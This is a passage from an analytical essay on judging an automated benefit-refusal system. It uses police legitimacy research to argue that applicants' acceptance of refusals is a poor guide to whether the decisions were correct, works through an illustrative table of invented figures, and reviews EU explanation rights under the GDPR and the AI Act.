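CourTools does not measure how judges behave. *Police Legitimacy* (Worden and McLean, 2017) describes a study of police in Schenectady and Syracuse, New York, that recorded both citizens' opinions and officers' conduct. Twice a month for eighteen months, researchers interviewed a sample of people who had dealt with the police. They then presented the results at monthly management meetings, where commanders normally discussed crime figures. The presentations covered eight questions, such as whether officers had considered the person's views.

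*Procedural Justice and Management Accountability*, by the same researchers, reports no detectable rise in citizens' ratings. Officers' conduct did improve on one of Schenectady's three platoons, where the commander and supervisors consistently supported the effort. Elsewhere, some managers mentioned it only occasionally, and others dismissed it.

The ratings had limited room to rise, since 60 to 65 per cent of people already gave scores in the high range (*Procedural Justice in Citizens’ Subjective Experiences*). They were also a poor guide to what officers did. *Citizens’ Subjective Experience and Police Action* compared citizens' ratings with the scores trained observers gave to recordings of 411 encounters in Schenectady. Citizens' ratings correlated at only 0.14 with officers' fair actions and at −0.31 with their unfair ones. Together, the two explained at most 12 per cent of the variation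 in ratings. When officers showed little procedural justice, half of the citizens still rated them very highly.

Mistakes in the other direction were rarer. Officers arrested one woman after a fight with her former partner. They explained the law to her, let her change her clothes and avoided arresting her in front of her children, but she still gave them a very poor rating.

People who had been arrested, the group most like refused applicants, were harder to please, and their ratings were more closely related to officers' conduct. When officers showed them little procedural justice, fewer than a quarter gave very high ratings. This is mildly encouraging for surveys of people a system has ruled against, but a more detailed analysis found few differences between types of encounter.

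Errors in the interviews and the observers' scores would make the correlations look weaker than they are, though Worden and McLean think the true relationship is still modest. An experiment at roadside breath tests in Queensland found that a fairer script improved drivers' opinions. But only about 13 per cent of drivers replied, and later studies with the same design did not reproduce the result.

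Worden and McLean conclude in *Reflections on Police Reform* that researchers must sharply distinguish how fairly people feel they were treated from how fairly officers acted. The benefit agency should therefore report evidence about its decisions on the same page as applicants' opinions.

### A one-page report for the benefit agency

Suppose the agency introduced a new refusal letter at the start of this year. An outside team surveys refused applicants and reviews a random sample of 2,000 refusals a year, whether or not anyone appealed them. "Acceptance" means agreeing with the statement "I think the refusal was correct". All the figures are invented.

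| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Change in losers' trust, automated system (scale of 1 to 7) | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Change in losers' trust, human officials | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Response rate after the ruling | 60% | 60% |
| Trusted the system before the ruling | 60% | 60% |
| Trust retention among people who replied | 70% | 75% |
| Trust retention, possible range for everyone | 42–82% | 45–85% |
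| Knew they could appeal | 75% | 75% |
| Appeal rate | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Overturn rate | 53% | 47% |
| Wrong refusals, of all refusals | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong refusals, of those nobody appealed | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Acceptance, everyone refused | 66% | 72.5% |
| Acceptance, rightly refused | 70% | 75% |
| Acceptance, wrongly refused | 30% | 50% |
| Right-wrong acceptance gap | 40 points | 25 points |
| Gap among people with higher education | 50 points | 40 points |
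| Gap among people without higher education | 30 points | 10 points |

The system still wrongly refused about 1,000 people, and about 500 of them now think the refusal was correct, up from 300. Appeals corrected 140 mistakes, down from 200. An official who looked only at the overturn rate would think the year had gone well, since fewer of the appeals succeeded. Trust also fell less than before, and fewer people appealed.

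Some of these changes could be chance. The small rise in wrong refusals that nobody appealed is well within the margin of error. Acceptance among the wrongly refused rose by 20 points, which is more than the margin of about 12. Among people without higher education, the gap in acceptance between right and wrong refusals is 10 points, with a margin of about 13, so their acceptance may no longer depend on whether a refusal was right.

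### What to do when the figures change

The agency should decide how it will respond to each possible result before it sees the figures, so that it can't explain away results it dislikes.

If acceptance falls by more than 4 points, the agency should hold an inquiry rather than impose a penalty. With about 1,200 replies a year, chance alone can produce a change of almost that size. A fall can also be a good sign, for instance if a clearer letter helps wrongly refused people spot mistakes. Investigators should first check whether the fall came from people who were rightly or wrongly refused. If acceptance of human officials' refusals fell just as much, the cause is probably something other than the system, such as a cut in the benefit.

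A rise in acceptance should count as good only if the number of wrongly refused people who accept the decision has not risen. The agency should use the number rather than the percentage because the percentage can rise when the agency fixes its most obvious errors. By this rule, the rise from 66 to 72.5 per cent is a warning, and the agency should go back to the old letter until it knows why more wrongly refused people are accepting.

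This rule works only with enough reviews. If the team had answers from only 30 wrongly refused people each year, even a rise from 30 to 50 per cent would be within the margin of about 24 points. The agency should then say that it doesn't know whether the rise in overall acceptance is good news.

Someone independent of the agency should choose the sample, run the survey, appoint the reviewers and publish the results. People tend to soften their criticism when the agency is asking, and staff might invite only the applicants they expect to be pleased. The CourTools guide recommends that judges and court staff personally encourage people to take part, which probably brings in more replies but also lets staff choose whom to encourage. Independent surveys are expensive, and neither Schenectady nor Syracuse could afford to continue theirs. An agency with little money would do better to run a careful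 survey every two years than a poor one every month.

The agency should not use the score, the appeal rate or the number of complaints to train AI models, choose between letters or set staff bonuses, because these uses would reward a soothing letter as readily as a correct decision.

### Whether a score needs consequences

The police study also supports the opposite view, that managers ignore a measure if it has no consequences for them. Commanders in Schenectady and Syracuse expected the ratings would not change what their superiors wanted from them, and they were right. The researchers seldom heard anyone ask a commander what he or she had done to make policing fairer. A benefit agency's managers will probably attend to costs and processing times if they answer for those but not for how they treat applicants.

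This is a good argument for consequences, but not for a bonus tied to ratings. The platoon that improved seems to have done so because its supervisors took an interest, though this is only one platoon. Citizens' ratings barely changed when conduct did, so a bonus based on them might have paid that platoon nothing.

One compromise is to set only a minimum score. If acceptance among rightly refused people fell below, say, 50 per cent, managers would have to explain why and produce a plan, but they would gain nothing by raising it from 70 to 90. This removes most of the temptation to manipulate people when the score is comfortably above the minimum, but not when it is close. A minimum therefore works better for a measure that is harder to fake and plainly good for applicants, such as the share who know they can appeal.

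Another is to reward managers for correcting errors. An agency paid for each correction could make careless decisions and then collect money for fixing them, so it would be better to reward a fall in the number of wrong refusals left standing, as estimated by the independent reviewers. Last year that number was about 800. If the agency searched its records and corrected 300 of those refusals, the number would drop to about 500, whereas a soothing letter would not reduce it. The agency could still cheat by approving everyone, so the reviewers would need to check a sample of approvals too.

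Managers could also be required to publish a reply to the report within, say, 60 days, stating what they will change. They would then face consequences for ignoring the figures but not for getting bad ones. Combining a duty to reply with a reward for leaving fewer errors uncorrected seems best, though the police study tested neither.

### Why applicants still need explanations and reviews

Even a very good score would not help a wrongly refused applicant. If 95 per cent of refused people accepted their refusals, she would still need to know which income figure the system used and to have someone correct it. European law gives each person rights of this kind, regardless of what other applicants think.

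Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law allows them and includes suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A benefit agency would normally rely on a law, so a claimant's protection would depend on that law's safeguards. The EU was still negotiating proposed changes to the GDPR in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

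SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a firm must explain, in a way the person can follow, how it actually reached the decision, including what data about her it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the firm says the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

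According to the Court's press release, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Measuring whether people accept the decision doesn't test this, since an empty phrase like "applicable regulations" can make a decision seem fairer without helping anyone challenge it. The Court also suggested that a firm could tell people how different data would have changed the result, but the mortgage example showed that this can still leave a mistake hidden.

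The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and if other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

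Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but a refused applicant may not be able to use it yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for systems like the benefit agency's. Article 86 is not in those sections, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are, so an agency could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. For systems already in use by 2 December 2027, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026, also gives December 2027 as the start of the rules for this group of high-risk systems.

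An explanation of how a system reached a decision doesn't necessarily justify it. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income. The bank justifies the refusal by its policy of lending responsibly. Even if the bank's figures are right, she can argue that the policy is unfair. Diakopoulos adds that organisations may withhold information or delay, and that groups often have more resources for such disputes than individuals.

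Legal rights, like appeals, mainly help the people who use them. The 500 people who were wrongly refused but think the decision was correct have no obvious reason to ask for an explanation. The independent review can find some of them, and the agency can use a pattern in their cases to find the others.

The agency should keep survey answers out of applicants' files. The Australian department that ran Robodebt treated starting a payment plan as admitting the debt, and a benefit agency could misuse the survey answer "I think the refusal was correct" in the same way. An applicant who gives that answer may later find a missing payslip, and she should get the same review as anyone else.
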